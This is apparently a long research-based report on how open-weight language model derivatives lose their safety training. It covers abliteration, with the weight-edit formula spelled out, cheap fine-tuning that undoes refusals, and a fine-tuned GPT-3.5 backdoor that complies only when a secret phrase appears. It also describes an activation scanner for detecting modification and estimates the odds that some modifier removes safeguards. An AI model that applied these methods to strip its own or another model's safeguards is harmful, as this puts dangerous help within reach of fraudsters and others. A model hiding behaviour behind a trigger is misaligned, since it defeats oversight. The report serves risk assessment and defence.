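These percentages are not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj's selection script favoured large and recent models from each family, which may comply more or less often than average. His test measured whether models complied, but a compliant answer about fraud or weapons may be useless. Some requests broke Chinese rules on political content, and many people outside China would not consider those requests unsafe.

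Lin and colleagues obtained a similar result with different models and 55 different prompts. Models they classed as having no safeguards answered 69% of the harmful prompts without refusing, while models with safeguards answered 23%. Compressed models answered 68%, compared with 72% for the versions they were made from, so a redistributor like Ines passes on nearly all of the effect of a producer's changes.

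### What people want them for

Most use is private, so the available evidence comes from model descriptions, public software and a few online conversations, each of which shows a different group of users.

Many of the descriptions mention sexual content. Of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues flagged, descriptions or tags linked 3,446 to sexual or other adult role-play, 2,369 to adult storytelling, 807 to unrestricted coding, 413 to offensive cybersecurity and 390 to medical advice or anatomy. Some models belonged to several groups. The largest group, with 5,056 models, was advertised only as generally uncensored. Weidmann, who made Heretic, told NPR that he objects to a few companies deciding what a model may generate, and some people who publish all-purpose models may share that view.

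Security work is another motive. Testers may need a model that will imitate an attacker, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police could use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Modified models also have a commercial market. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that a company now sells access to them for testing defences. Customers can add their own limits, but the company does not yet have robust identity checks, so a criminal could presumably pose as a tester. 10a Labs found that another company, Venice.ai, had commissioned a safety-removed model from a well-known producer. Redistributors then made 73 versions of it.

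Criminals use these models too, but the direct evidence is small in scale. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings about models without safeguards. Most advertised applications for purposes such as writing malicious code, and in the rest experienced users explained how to build one at home. NPR cites a user on a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic to somebody planning scam calls, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" model about explosives. These reports show that some people want to use the models for serious crimes, but give little evidence about whether the models helped them.

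Estimates of malicious use in public software differ widely. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a safety-removed model. It classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Lin and colleagues had earlier found 229 such applications and judged 14, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14, including one that imitated Hitler, offered role-play or storytelling with adult or offensive content.

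The difference could reflect a real change, since new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The different methods are at least as likely to explain it. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read each candidate, while 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier that no one had checked. 10a Labs also had no category for harmless software and called the remaining 75% "ambiguous", although many of these were chatbots and document-processing tools. The 25% is a provisional figure for public code and does not show what share of users are criminals.

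### Image models need a separate estimate

These counts cover only language models. Sokhansanj left out image generators because they usually have far fewer weights, so people modify and run them at home much more often. He notes that people routinely use them to make pornography and fraudulent deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people.

The most serious known harm from modified open-weight models is the production of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). This is evidence of actual crimes, whereas much of the evidence about language models is about which requests they will answer.

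Searching for "uncensored" models would also be a poor way to estimate the risk from an image model. A language model normally has to stop refusing before it will help with a crime, but an image generator may have no refusals to remove. A modifier can make it dangerous by training it on pictures of a particular person or kind of abuse. If Corvid planned to release an image model, it would need to count derivatives by what they produce, and the percentages for Alder would not apply.

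### Finding models that carry no label

Ines's copy of Alder has no declared parent, and a keyword search would miss it if she also left out the word "uncensored". Testing every model on the platform is impractical. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing one takes at least ten minutes, so a single machine would need over 13 years to install 700,000 models.

Once a model is running, a quick scan of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, may help show whether its safety training has been removed. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) describes a scanner he built at Google Cloud. It relies on the idea that safety training makes a model's activations for harmful requests differ clearly from those for harmless ones.

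The scanner runs 16 pairs of requests through the model. The two requests in a pair have similar wording, but only one is harmful, such as building a bomb rather than a birdhouse. The scanner averages the activations for each group and draws a line from one average to the other. It then gives every request a score according to its position along that line, and calculates

separation = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ*

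where *μ*₁ is the mean score of the harmful requests, *μ*₀ that of the harmless ones, and *σ* the typical spread of scores within a group. Messenger treats a separation above 3.5 as a sign of intact safety training and one below 2 as a sign that there is none. Values in between produce a warning.

He tried this on 14 models and also gave each of them 20 harmful requests:

| Models | Separation | Harmful requests answered |
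|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary chat models | 4.55–8.37 | 5–57% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, also an ordinary chat model | 1.39 | 95% |
| Two base models | 0.48–0.69 | 75–88% |
| Two models trained on data without refusals | 1.32–1.38 | 82–95% |
| Abliterated Llama 3.1 | 3.33 | 93% |
| Abliterated Gemma 2 | 4.54 | 100% |
| "Uncensored" fine-tune of Llama 3.1 | 5.45 | 97% |

The scanner flagged three of the five deliberately modified models. It also flagged the Mistral model, which answered nearly everything although its maker had published it as an ordinary chat model. Messenger also predicted the category of each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, and was right for 10 of them (71%). He argues that in two of the four errors, the scanner's prediction matched the model's behaviour better than its label did.

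The measurements are also imprecise. Messenger estimated how much each would vary with a different choice of requests, and for 62% of them the likely range included the 3.5 threshold. Fourteen models are also too few to show how often the scanner would fail across the thousands on Hugging Face.

When a model's parent is known, Messenger also compares the two. The scanner measures how similar the direction separating harmful from harmless requests is in both models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A derivative fails if the similarity is below 0.8 or if the separation between harmful and harmless requests has changed by more than 20%. Abliterated Llama scored 0.55 and failed.

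Messenger reports that this comparison also catches the abliterated Gemma, but his figures make that doubtful. At the layer the scanner normally uses, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity fell below 0.8 only at some other layers. The "uncensored" fine-tune of Llama passed both checks because its maker had changed its answers but barely changed the measured activations.

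The comparison also can't be used on a model like Ines's until somebody identifies its parent, perhaps with a tool that compares weights, such as modelDNA. Corvid would probably do better to ask the most popular suspected derivatives a set of harmful questions. Messenger's 20 requests took two to three minutes per model, compared with 10 to 40 seconds for a scan, and each of the five modified models answered at least 82% of them. A modifier who wanted to hide the change could train a model to refuse well-known test questions, so Corvid should write its own.

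## How modification removes safety training, on purpose or by accident

Safety training is easy to remove because it mostly changes how a model responds to harmful requests and leaves the information stored in the model almost unchanged. A modifier can undo it with a little further training or by editing the weights directly. Modifiers can also weaken it by accident while training a model for a harmless purpose.

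### The Llama 2 experiments

The best-known early evidence comes from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023 after extensive safety training. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes the process. The developers trained the model on examples of safe answers, and they built a second model to score answers for safety and used its scores as rewards. They also had the model answer requests that began with an instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction.

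Within months, researchers had undone this safety training. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, removed it from the 13-billion-weight version for less than $200. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed it from the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights by training adapters on a single graphics processor (GPU). Their budget of under $200 covered both the training examples and the hardware.

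Meta's 70-billion-weight model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the modified version refused five. The modified version also refused five of another 520 requests. Because software counted the refusals by looking for stock phrases such as an apology, a person also read every answer in the set of 783 and added any refusals the software had missed.

The model kept almost all of its other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, went from 62% to 63%, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, went from 82% to 83%. Although none of the training examples concerned copyright, the modified model refused only about 12 of 103 requests to infringe it.

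Lermen and colleagues pointed out that Meta's paper described its safety training and testing in detail but did not discuss what would happen if somebody fine-tuned the model to remove that training. It is worth checking any developer's safety report for the same gap, because a low rate of harmful answers from the published model is no evidence of how the model will behave after modification.

The computing time needed to remove safety training has since fallen further. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts it at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. These are rough figures from researchers who wanted to show how easy removal is, but even a few hundred GPU-hours would not have stopped a determined hobbyist. The remaining obstacle was skill, and automated tools such as Heretic have since reduced how much is needed.

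### Why a little training undoes so much

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how little fine-tuning was enough to undermine a model's safety training. They collected 330 harmful requests covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most harmful. Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of Llama-2-7b-Chat's answers scored 5. That rose to 50% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, and to 80% after fine-tuning on 100.

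The same thing happened to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. Ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, raised the rate at which it complied with harmful requests from 1.8% to 88.8%. None of the test requests appeared in the training examples, so the models had learned to comply in general rather than memorising answers.

Ten examples could undo safety training that used thousands or even millions, and Qi and colleagues suggest this is because safety training makes only fairly shallow changes to a model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews later research that points the same way. In one experiment it cites, a model trained to avoid toxic text kept its ability to produce such text and had learned only to bypass it. Another study estimated that about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety.

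This would also explain why safety training costs more to add than to remove. The releaser has to teach the model to recognise many kinds of harmful request, including disguised ones, while the modifier has much less to teach because the model can already produce the answers. The amount a developer spent on safety training is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to remove it.

A modifier can also hide the removal. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave well unless a request contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it. Testing with ordinary questions can reveal that a derivative has lost its safety training, but passing does not prove the training is intact.

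### Editing out the refusal direction

A modifier can remove refusals without further training by using refusal-direction ablation, or abliteration. The method came from research into why models refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights.

A model's activation at any point is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. Each layer adds to it. Arditi and colleagues compared the average activation for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones, as Messenger later did in his scanner. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave them an arrow pointing from "harmless" towards "harmful".

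The researchers then tested whether this direction controls refusal. Removing it from the activations made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Removing the direction from the activations has to be repeated each time the model runs. A modifier can make the change permanent by editing the weights. If *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1, each block of weights *W* that adds to the activation becomes

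*W*′ = *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*

Here *r*ᵀ*W* measures how far each column of *W* points along *r*. Multiplying by *r* turns each measurement into a vector along *r*, which the edit subtracts from the corresponding column.

For example, suppose *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and the column is (2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part of the column that points along *r* is 2*r*, or (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting that part leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has nothing along *r* because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The edit doesn't change a column such as (4, −3), which already has nothing along *r*.

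Each block of weights adds a weighted sum of its columns to the activation. Once no column has a component along *r*, the sum has none either, so later layers never receive the signal that led the model to refuse.

The edit removes one dimension, which is half of what the layer can express when there are only two numbers. In a model whose activations hold 4,096 numbers, it is one dimension in 4,096, which probably helps to explain why the edit does so little other damage. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of the edit at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

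They tested six of the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Model | Original | Edited, with default instructions | Edited, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
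| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The default instructions are a system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation. Llama 2's contains explicit safety rules, which made even the edited model refuse more harmful requests. Qwen's is minimal and made little difference, although Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording alone explains the contrast.

The edited 70-billion-parameter model complied with 4.4% of the requests with its system prompt and 62.9% without it. Meta could have truthfully reported only the lower figure, but anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can delete the system prompt. An assessor should therefore ask which instructions were in place when a developer measured how well its model's refusals survive modification.

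### What ablation costs and what it cannot add

Arditi and colleagues also tested the edited models' general abilities. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 percentage points on MMLU, −0.4 to +0.7 on ARC (school science), and −0.7 to +1.5 on GSM8K (school mathematics).

The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that have a popular but false answer. All five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on it. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. Removing a model's refusals may therefore also remove some of its caution about false claims.

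Young found similarly small losses in performance in newer models. He made 42 edited versions of ten models, and their average scores across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But two of the four additional versions he made to check a technical point lost more, 8.1 and 21.4 points.

Young also gave the edited models 350 harmless requests, and 41 of the 42 refused significantly fewer of these than the originals had. This would make the edited models more helpful to many users, including people who complain that models refuse reasonable questions, but the editing also removes justified refusals.

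Ablation removes a model's refusals without adding knowledge. If Corvid's model Alder never learned how to make a particular toxin, removing its refusals will make it answer, but the answer will be a guess. Young cites an experiment with security tasks in which ablation raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, while its score on the tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, edited models complied with requests to plant weaknesses in code, but how often they succeeded depended on their size.

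A model may answer a request without refusing and still do no harm. In Young's main tests, an automatic classifier labelled about three-quarters of such answers harmful. The rest could have been vague, evasive or wrong. The classifier did not check whether the answers it labelled harmful would work in practice.

The danger of a safety-removed model therefore depends mostly on the knowledge in the original model, so the releaser of a strong model has more reason for concern than the releaser of a weak one. Fine-tuning, however, can add knowledge as well as remove refusals. Siân added medical knowledge to Alder, and another modifier could add more dangerous knowledge.

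### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for directions that met two conditions. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

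They found many such directions, which form a mathematical cone. In two dimensions, a cone with edges (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains any mixture of the two in positive amounts, such as (0.6, 0.8), but not (1, −1). Every direction inside a refusal cone controls refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues concluded that models have more than one mechanism for refusing, after finding several directions that stayed unaffected when they removed the others. They used this test because even perpendicular directions can affect each other when later layers mix them, so several directions could still be versions of one mechanism.

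Young's review includes contrary evidence. One group found several distinct refusal directions, but adjusting any of them had nearly the same effect on the model's behaviour. Another found that a single direction was enough to control safety refusals. A third group found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B and some smaller ones that modified its effect.

The original finding and the later one conflict less than they seem. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is often enough to stop a model refusing, and described their work as proof that such a direction exists. They also acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Wollschläger and colleagues later showed that other directions also work.

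For a releaser, the dispute matters mainly when judging defences. If a developer claims to have protected a model by hiding or scrambling its refusal direction, the protection depends on whether a modifier could find another one. The dispute also affects estimates of how much ability a model loses through ablation. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions that reduced the loss on TruthfulQA by 40% on average, so part of the earlier loss came from an imprecise choice of direction. Ablation may therefore do less damage as techniques improve.

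### Whether newer models are harder to modify

Developers have had since 2023 to respond to these findings, and the maker of one removal tool claims that ordinary ablation often fails on the latest models. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models. Four pairs, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families, consisted of models with 22 to 32 billion weights. The fifth consisted of two smaller Qwen models. He edited each model in several ways, using the same limited amount of automated searching, then sent it 972 harmful requests. Another model, WildGuard, classified each answer as a refusal or not.

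Safety training was not consistently harder to remove from the newer models. Depending on the pair and the kind of edit, the newer model kept from 26 percentage points less refusal than the older one to 37 points more. In each of the four larger pairs, at least one edit left the newer model with no more refusal than the older one.

Some of the increases may mostly reflect how often the models refused before editing, rather than how well they resist it. The unedited Qwen3.8-27B refused 90% of the harmful requests, compared with 77% for Qwen2.5-32B, so editing could remove more refusals. The newer Mistral Small also refused more often than its predecessor before editing.

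The results are also noisy. Young edited each of the larger models only once with each method. When he repeated the edits on the small pair with a different random starting point, refusal rates typically changed by about nine points, and in one case by 25. Only the increase in the OLMo pair, for one kind of edit, could be clearly distinguished from this variation under both of his statistical models.

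The choice of test questions also mattered. For one kind of edit, the newer Gemma model appeared harder to modify, but that result came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled himself. On the public test sets, the newer model appeared easier to modify. The method of counting refusals also affected the results. Searching for stock phrases and using WildGuard gave similar averages across models, but their results for individual models differed by an average of seven points. Nobody checked either method against human judgements, so it is unclear which was more accurate.

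A determined modifier could also get lower refusal rates than Young did. He compared his models with eight versions that other people had already published, and four of those refused less often than his best. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, against 14.0% for his best, and its ability scores had barely changed.

Corvid therefore can't assume that Alder will resist ablation just because it is new. If a developer reports that its latest model kept most of its refusals after editing, the testers may only have stopped early. An assessor needs to know how long the testers searched, how many attempts they made and whether the model kept fewer refusals once the public had modified it.

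### Losing safety training by accident

Siân wanted to keep Alder's safety training when she fine-tuned it for her hospital. Qi and colleagues tested what happens to safety training in cases like hers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular collections of harmless examples, then repeated their test with 330 harmful requests. Two of the collections, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and a third, LLaVA-Instruct, teaches a model to discuss images. The table shows the share of requests that received the most harmful kind of answer.

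| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

After training on Alpaca, Llama 2 gave 53 such answers, up from one. Deliberate removal produces far more, but a hospital or a school would still consider 53 a serious failure. The researchers had used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2, so careless training did not cause this. When they used more aggressive settings, the model generally lost more of its safety training.

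Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may gradually forget its safety training as it learns something else, because both depend on the same weights. Or the new examples may train it to be as helpful as possible, which conflicts with refusing. If the second explanation is right, a dataset in which the assistant always complies could weaken safety training more than a dataset of clinical summaries. The experiment did not cover data as specialised as Siân's, so her model might have lost more or less than the models tested.

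Both models' ability to refuse requests also declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects. If Siân asked her model a few questions about weapons and it refused them all, she could wrongly conclude that its safety training had survived.

Someone fine-tuning a model can try to prevent the loss of safety training by including some refusals in the training data. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. When they added 250 examples of safe behaviour to the data, the rate was 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more did not keep helping.

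The two models in these experiments date from 2023, and Alder's safety training might be more durable. But the results still show that good intentions and harmless data don't guarantee that a derivative stays safe.

### Tests of real derivatives

Chen and colleagues, who counted the Hugging Face models for the platform totals, also tested how safety had changed in published models. They compared 105 pairs of parent and child models, chosen mostly for their high downloads. They gave each model 520 harmful requests and 4,900 tests of prompt injection, in which the text a model is processing contains an instruction that the user did not give. For instance, a hospital's summarising tool might obey a command hidden in a patient's letter.

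The 75 pairs that involved fine-tuning gave these results, in percentage points:

| Type of fine-tuning | Pairs | Median change in harmful requests answered | Median change in successful prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 19 | −3 | +22 |
| Adapters | 16 | −4 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 40 | −2 | +11 |

In their summary, Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights amplifies risks. Their results support this for prompt injection, where the risk rose by 16 to 36 points. Results for harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. The median fell slightly, but individual changes ranged from a 15-point fall to a 36-point rise, so some of these models had lost a large part of their safety training.

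Chen and colleagues' typical result is more reassuring than Qi and colleagues' result, perhaps because the two studies chose their models differently. Qi and colleagues started with models that refused almost everything, while Chen and colleagues chose pairs by popularity, so some of the parent models may have had little safety training to lose. People who make popular derivatives may also be more careful than the average person who modifies a model.

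Adapters seemed safer in this test, since most derivatives stayed about as risky as their parents. Chen and colleagues recommend adapters for anyone who puts safety first. But different people had trained these models on different data, and the data may explain the result. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) describes a more controlled comparison of LLaVA models, which process both images and text. With identical training data, the models with adapters gave more harmful answers than those in which all the weights had changed.

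The training data in that experiment contained some harmful examples. After the researchers removed them and retrained the models, the two approaches performed about equally well, but the models still recovered only part of their safety. Adapters may learn more from a few bad examples. The use of an adapter is not a good reason for an assessor to treat a derivative as safe.

The evidence on quantization is thin, and Chen and colleagues describe it inconsistently. They say in their introduction that quantization tends to raise the rate of harmful answers, especially at 2 bits, but in their detailed results the rate often drops suddenly at 2 bits. The drop was largest in two very small models, which also began to make up more facts, so they may have become too damaged to give a usable answer. At 4 and 8 bits, the models mostly behaved like the originals. Chen and colleagues tested only four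 models, but the compression that Ines does would probably not remove much safety training by itself from a model of Alder's size.

Merging was less predictable. In the eight merges that Chen and colleagues tested, the merged model's risks were usually close to those of its safest or riskiest parent, and rarely halfway between. The cases they describe concern made-up facts rather than harmful requests, and eight merges are too few to show which outcome is more likely. A modifier who has tested only one parent, or neither, can't tell in advance what the merged model will do.

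The estimate that 3% to 7% of Alder's derivatives will have their safety training removed therefore leaves out an unknown number of accidents. It came from counting models whose makers had mostly advertised the change, and people who weaken a model's refusals without noticing don't advertise it. Corvid can't get the missing number from Chen and colleagues' results either, because 19 pairs are too few to show what share of ordinary fine-tunes lose their refusals. If Siân's training had this effect, Alder-Clinic would still appear on Hugging Face as a medical model with an honest model card, and neither she nor Corvid would expect it to answer requests that Alder refuses.

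## Calculating the chance that at least one modifier removes safety training

The chance that someone deliberately removes safety training is easier to calculate than the chance of an accident like Siân's, which nobody can yet estimate. A releaser needs to know whether anyone will remove the training, because one published copy of the modified model can supply everyone else.

### From one modifier to many

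Suppose that *n* people modify a model, that each has the same small chance *p* of removing its safety training, and that they decide independently. Each leaves the safety training alone with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one removes it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Dividing the 3,471 original safety-removed models that 10a Labs found by the 427,475 declared fine-tunes on Hugging Face gives a rough value for *p* of about 0.8%. The two counts don't match well, because they cover different dates and the fine-tunes include every kind of model. Both count models rather than people, and some of the 3,471 are weight edits that their makers may not have labelled as fine-tunes.

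The earlier estimates for Alder provide a check. If 3% to 7% of derivatives have had their safety training removed and 28% of those are originals, separate removals make up between 0.8% and 2% of derivatives. The table uses both ends of that range.

| Modifiers | Chance of at least one removal if *p* is 0.8% | If *p* is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 18% |
| 100 | 55% | 87% |
| 500 | 98% | over 99.9% |
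| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If *p* is 0.8%, the chance that at least one modifier removes safety training reaches one half with 87 modifiers. If Alder attracts moderate interest, with 146 derivatives of which perhaps 70 to 114 are fine-tunes, the chance is between 43% and 60%. In the high case, with at least 6,000 fine-tunes, removal is practically certain. Lowering the chance to 40% in the high case would require a *p* of roughly one in 12,000, about 100 times smaller.

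### How well-meaning people produce a bad result

Most modifiers mean no harm, but their good intentions may not keep the risk low. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine *n* agents who care only about the common good, any of whom can carry out some act alone. Each agent wants to act only if the act's true value, *v*, is positive, but none of them knows *v*. Each has an estimate, *v* + *d*, where *d* is a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

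If the act is harmful, *v* is negative, and an agent goes ahead only when *d* is greater than −*v*. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the error is *x* or less. One agent then acts with probability 1 − *F*(−*v*), and at least one of *n* agents acts with probability

1 − *F*(−*v*)ⁿ

This is the earlier formula with *p* = 1 − *F*(−*v*). Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. *F*(1) is about 0.84, so a single agent acts about 16% of the time. At least one of five agents acts 58% of the time, and at least one of twenty acts 97%.

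The group in this example goes wrong even though nobody is malicious and the errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high, rather than on the average. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Bostrom and colleagues give Thomas Austin as one example. He imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

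The same mathematics applies to the reverse problem, in which keeping a model's safety training intact needs everyone's cooperation and any one agent can spoil it.

In their 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove that the chance of a mistake approaches 100% as the number of agents grows. The only exception is an act so bad that no possible error could make it look good. A releaser can't count on that exception, because there is no obvious limit to how badly one stranger among thousands could misjudge the act.

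If every modifier were weighing the common good as the model assumes, the 0.8% would correspond to a true value of −2.4. More than 99 in 100 modifiers would correctly judge removal a bad idea, but a group of 500 would still almost certainly include someone who disagreed.

### Remedies that strangers could follow

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest several ways to apply it, some of which need more contact between people than a hosting platform provides.

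| Remedy | Needs contact or coordination? | Could modifiers on a hosting platform follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share evidence and reasoning before deciding | Yes | Rarely, since most don't know who the others are |
| Act only if the estimate clears a higher bar | No | In principle, if they can guess how many others there are |
| Defer to existing laws, rules or customs | Yes, to establish them | Yes, where a clear rule exists |
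| Hold a majority vote and accept the result | Yes | No |
| Imagine the vote and act on the likely result | No | Yes, but they may guess wrongly |

A higher threshold for acting works well in theory. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values vary around zero about as much as the errors do, each of two agents should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.

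A thousand agents facing an act worth −1 need a much higher threshold for acting than a single agent does. To keep the group's chance of acting at the 16% that a single agent would have, each agent's chance must fall to about one in 5,800. This means an agent should act only if its estimate is above about 2.6, which would take an error of 3.6 standard deviations. If the true value were +1, about 5% of agents would still have estimates above that threshold, so at least one of the thousand would almost certainly act.

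Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, examined whether anyone would have a reason to break such a rule. He assumed that the agents want the same things, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate. He proved that the best strategy they can all share is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can improve the result by being the only one to switch. People with the same aims therefore wouldn't need anyone to enforce the rule.

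Modifiers will not all follow the rule, and a few exceptions are enough to make it ineffective. Suppose that 990 of the thousand agents act only if their estimate is above 2.6, but ten have never heard of the rule and act on any estimate above zero. The chance that at least one agent acts rises from 16% to 85%.

The imagined vote is easier for a hobbyist to understand. Before he edits Alder-Clinic, Tom could ask whether most people able to make the same edit would want a version without refusals to exist. But he might think of the users he meets on forums for uncensored models, who are not typical. He could also reason that most modifiers leave refusals alone because they don't care, rather than because they object to removing them.

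It is also unclear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to people able to act can leave out most of the people the act would affect. It can also leave out people who never learned how to act because they thought it was wrong. Automated tools have reduced this second problem, since almost anyone with suitable hardware can now remove a model's refusals. But the people affected can still be left out, since a fraud victim has no more say in Tom's imagined vote than in his actual decision.

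Deferring to existing rules is probably the most practical remedy when modifiers don't know each other. A modifier can follow a clear rule on the platform or in the model's licence without knowing anyone else's opinion. But someone has to write the rule first, and it restrains only people who choose to follow it or fear its enforcement.

### Modifiers copy one another

The formula assumes that each modifier decides independently, but Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real agents often share information. Modifiers also appear not to be independent, since a few accounts make a large share of the originals and many modifiers got the same method from Heretic. 10a Labs found that Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each.

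Interest also clusters around certain kinds of model. Those with three to eight billion weights made up 41% of the repositories 10a Labs collected. A model too large for home computers, or too weak to justify the effort, might attract many ordinary modifiers but nobody who wants to remove its refusals.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that no one cares to remove a given model's safety training. The chance of removal then can't exceed 70%, however many people modify the model. If *p* still averages 0.8% across all releases, it must be about 1.14% for the models that do attract interest. The chance of at least one removal is then 48% with 100 modifiers and 70% with 500, compared with 55% and 98% under independence. Going from 500 modifiers to 5,000 adds almost nothing, because the remaining uncertainty is whether anyone cares to remove that model's safety training at all.

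Copying can also raise the odds, especially for an obscure model. Some accounts work through new releases almost as a routine. If *s* is the chance that one of them picks up a particular model, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With four ordinary modifiers and *p* at 0.8%, the original formula gives a 3% chance of removal. If there is also a 50% chance that someone who routinely removes safety training will work on the model, the chance of removal rises to 52%. The second calculation is a better guide than the original formula for a small release that runs well on home hardware.

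Corvid could avoid most of these assumptions by listing 20 earlier models of about Alder's size and expected popularity and checking how many have at least one public version with safety training removed. If 14 do, 70% is a reasonable starting point, and Corvid doesn't need to know *p* or how much the modifiers copied one another. The real figure is probably higher, because the count would miss unlabelled and private versions and people will have had less time to modify the newest models on the list.

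### When modifiers want different things

In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, people who remove safety training have misjudged its value, but many people who do this in practice would reject that description. Someone who wants an AI model for adult fiction, or who objects on principle to companies setting limits, may understand what removing the training does and still prefer the result. A fraudster may agree with the releaser that removing it is bad for society and do it anyway.

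According to a note in the 2013 working paper, selfish agents can make choices that are bad for the common good either because their interests conflict with it or because they overestimate what they will gain. Sharing evidence might correct the overestimate but would not remove the conflict.

The at-least-one formula still works despite this difficulty because it requires only the chance that a modifier removes safety training, whatever the motive. The claim that removal happens "too often" is weaker because it depends on an agreed idea of what is good. A releaser can therefore use the formula to forecast removal without accepting that everyone who removes safety training is making a mistake. But the releaser shouldn't expect an appeal to the common good to change the forecast much.

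### From a modified copy to actual harm

A single copy posted online with its safety training removed can lead to serious harm only if the model contains dangerous knowledge, the copy spreads or reaches someone who would misuse it, and that person is able to use what it provides.

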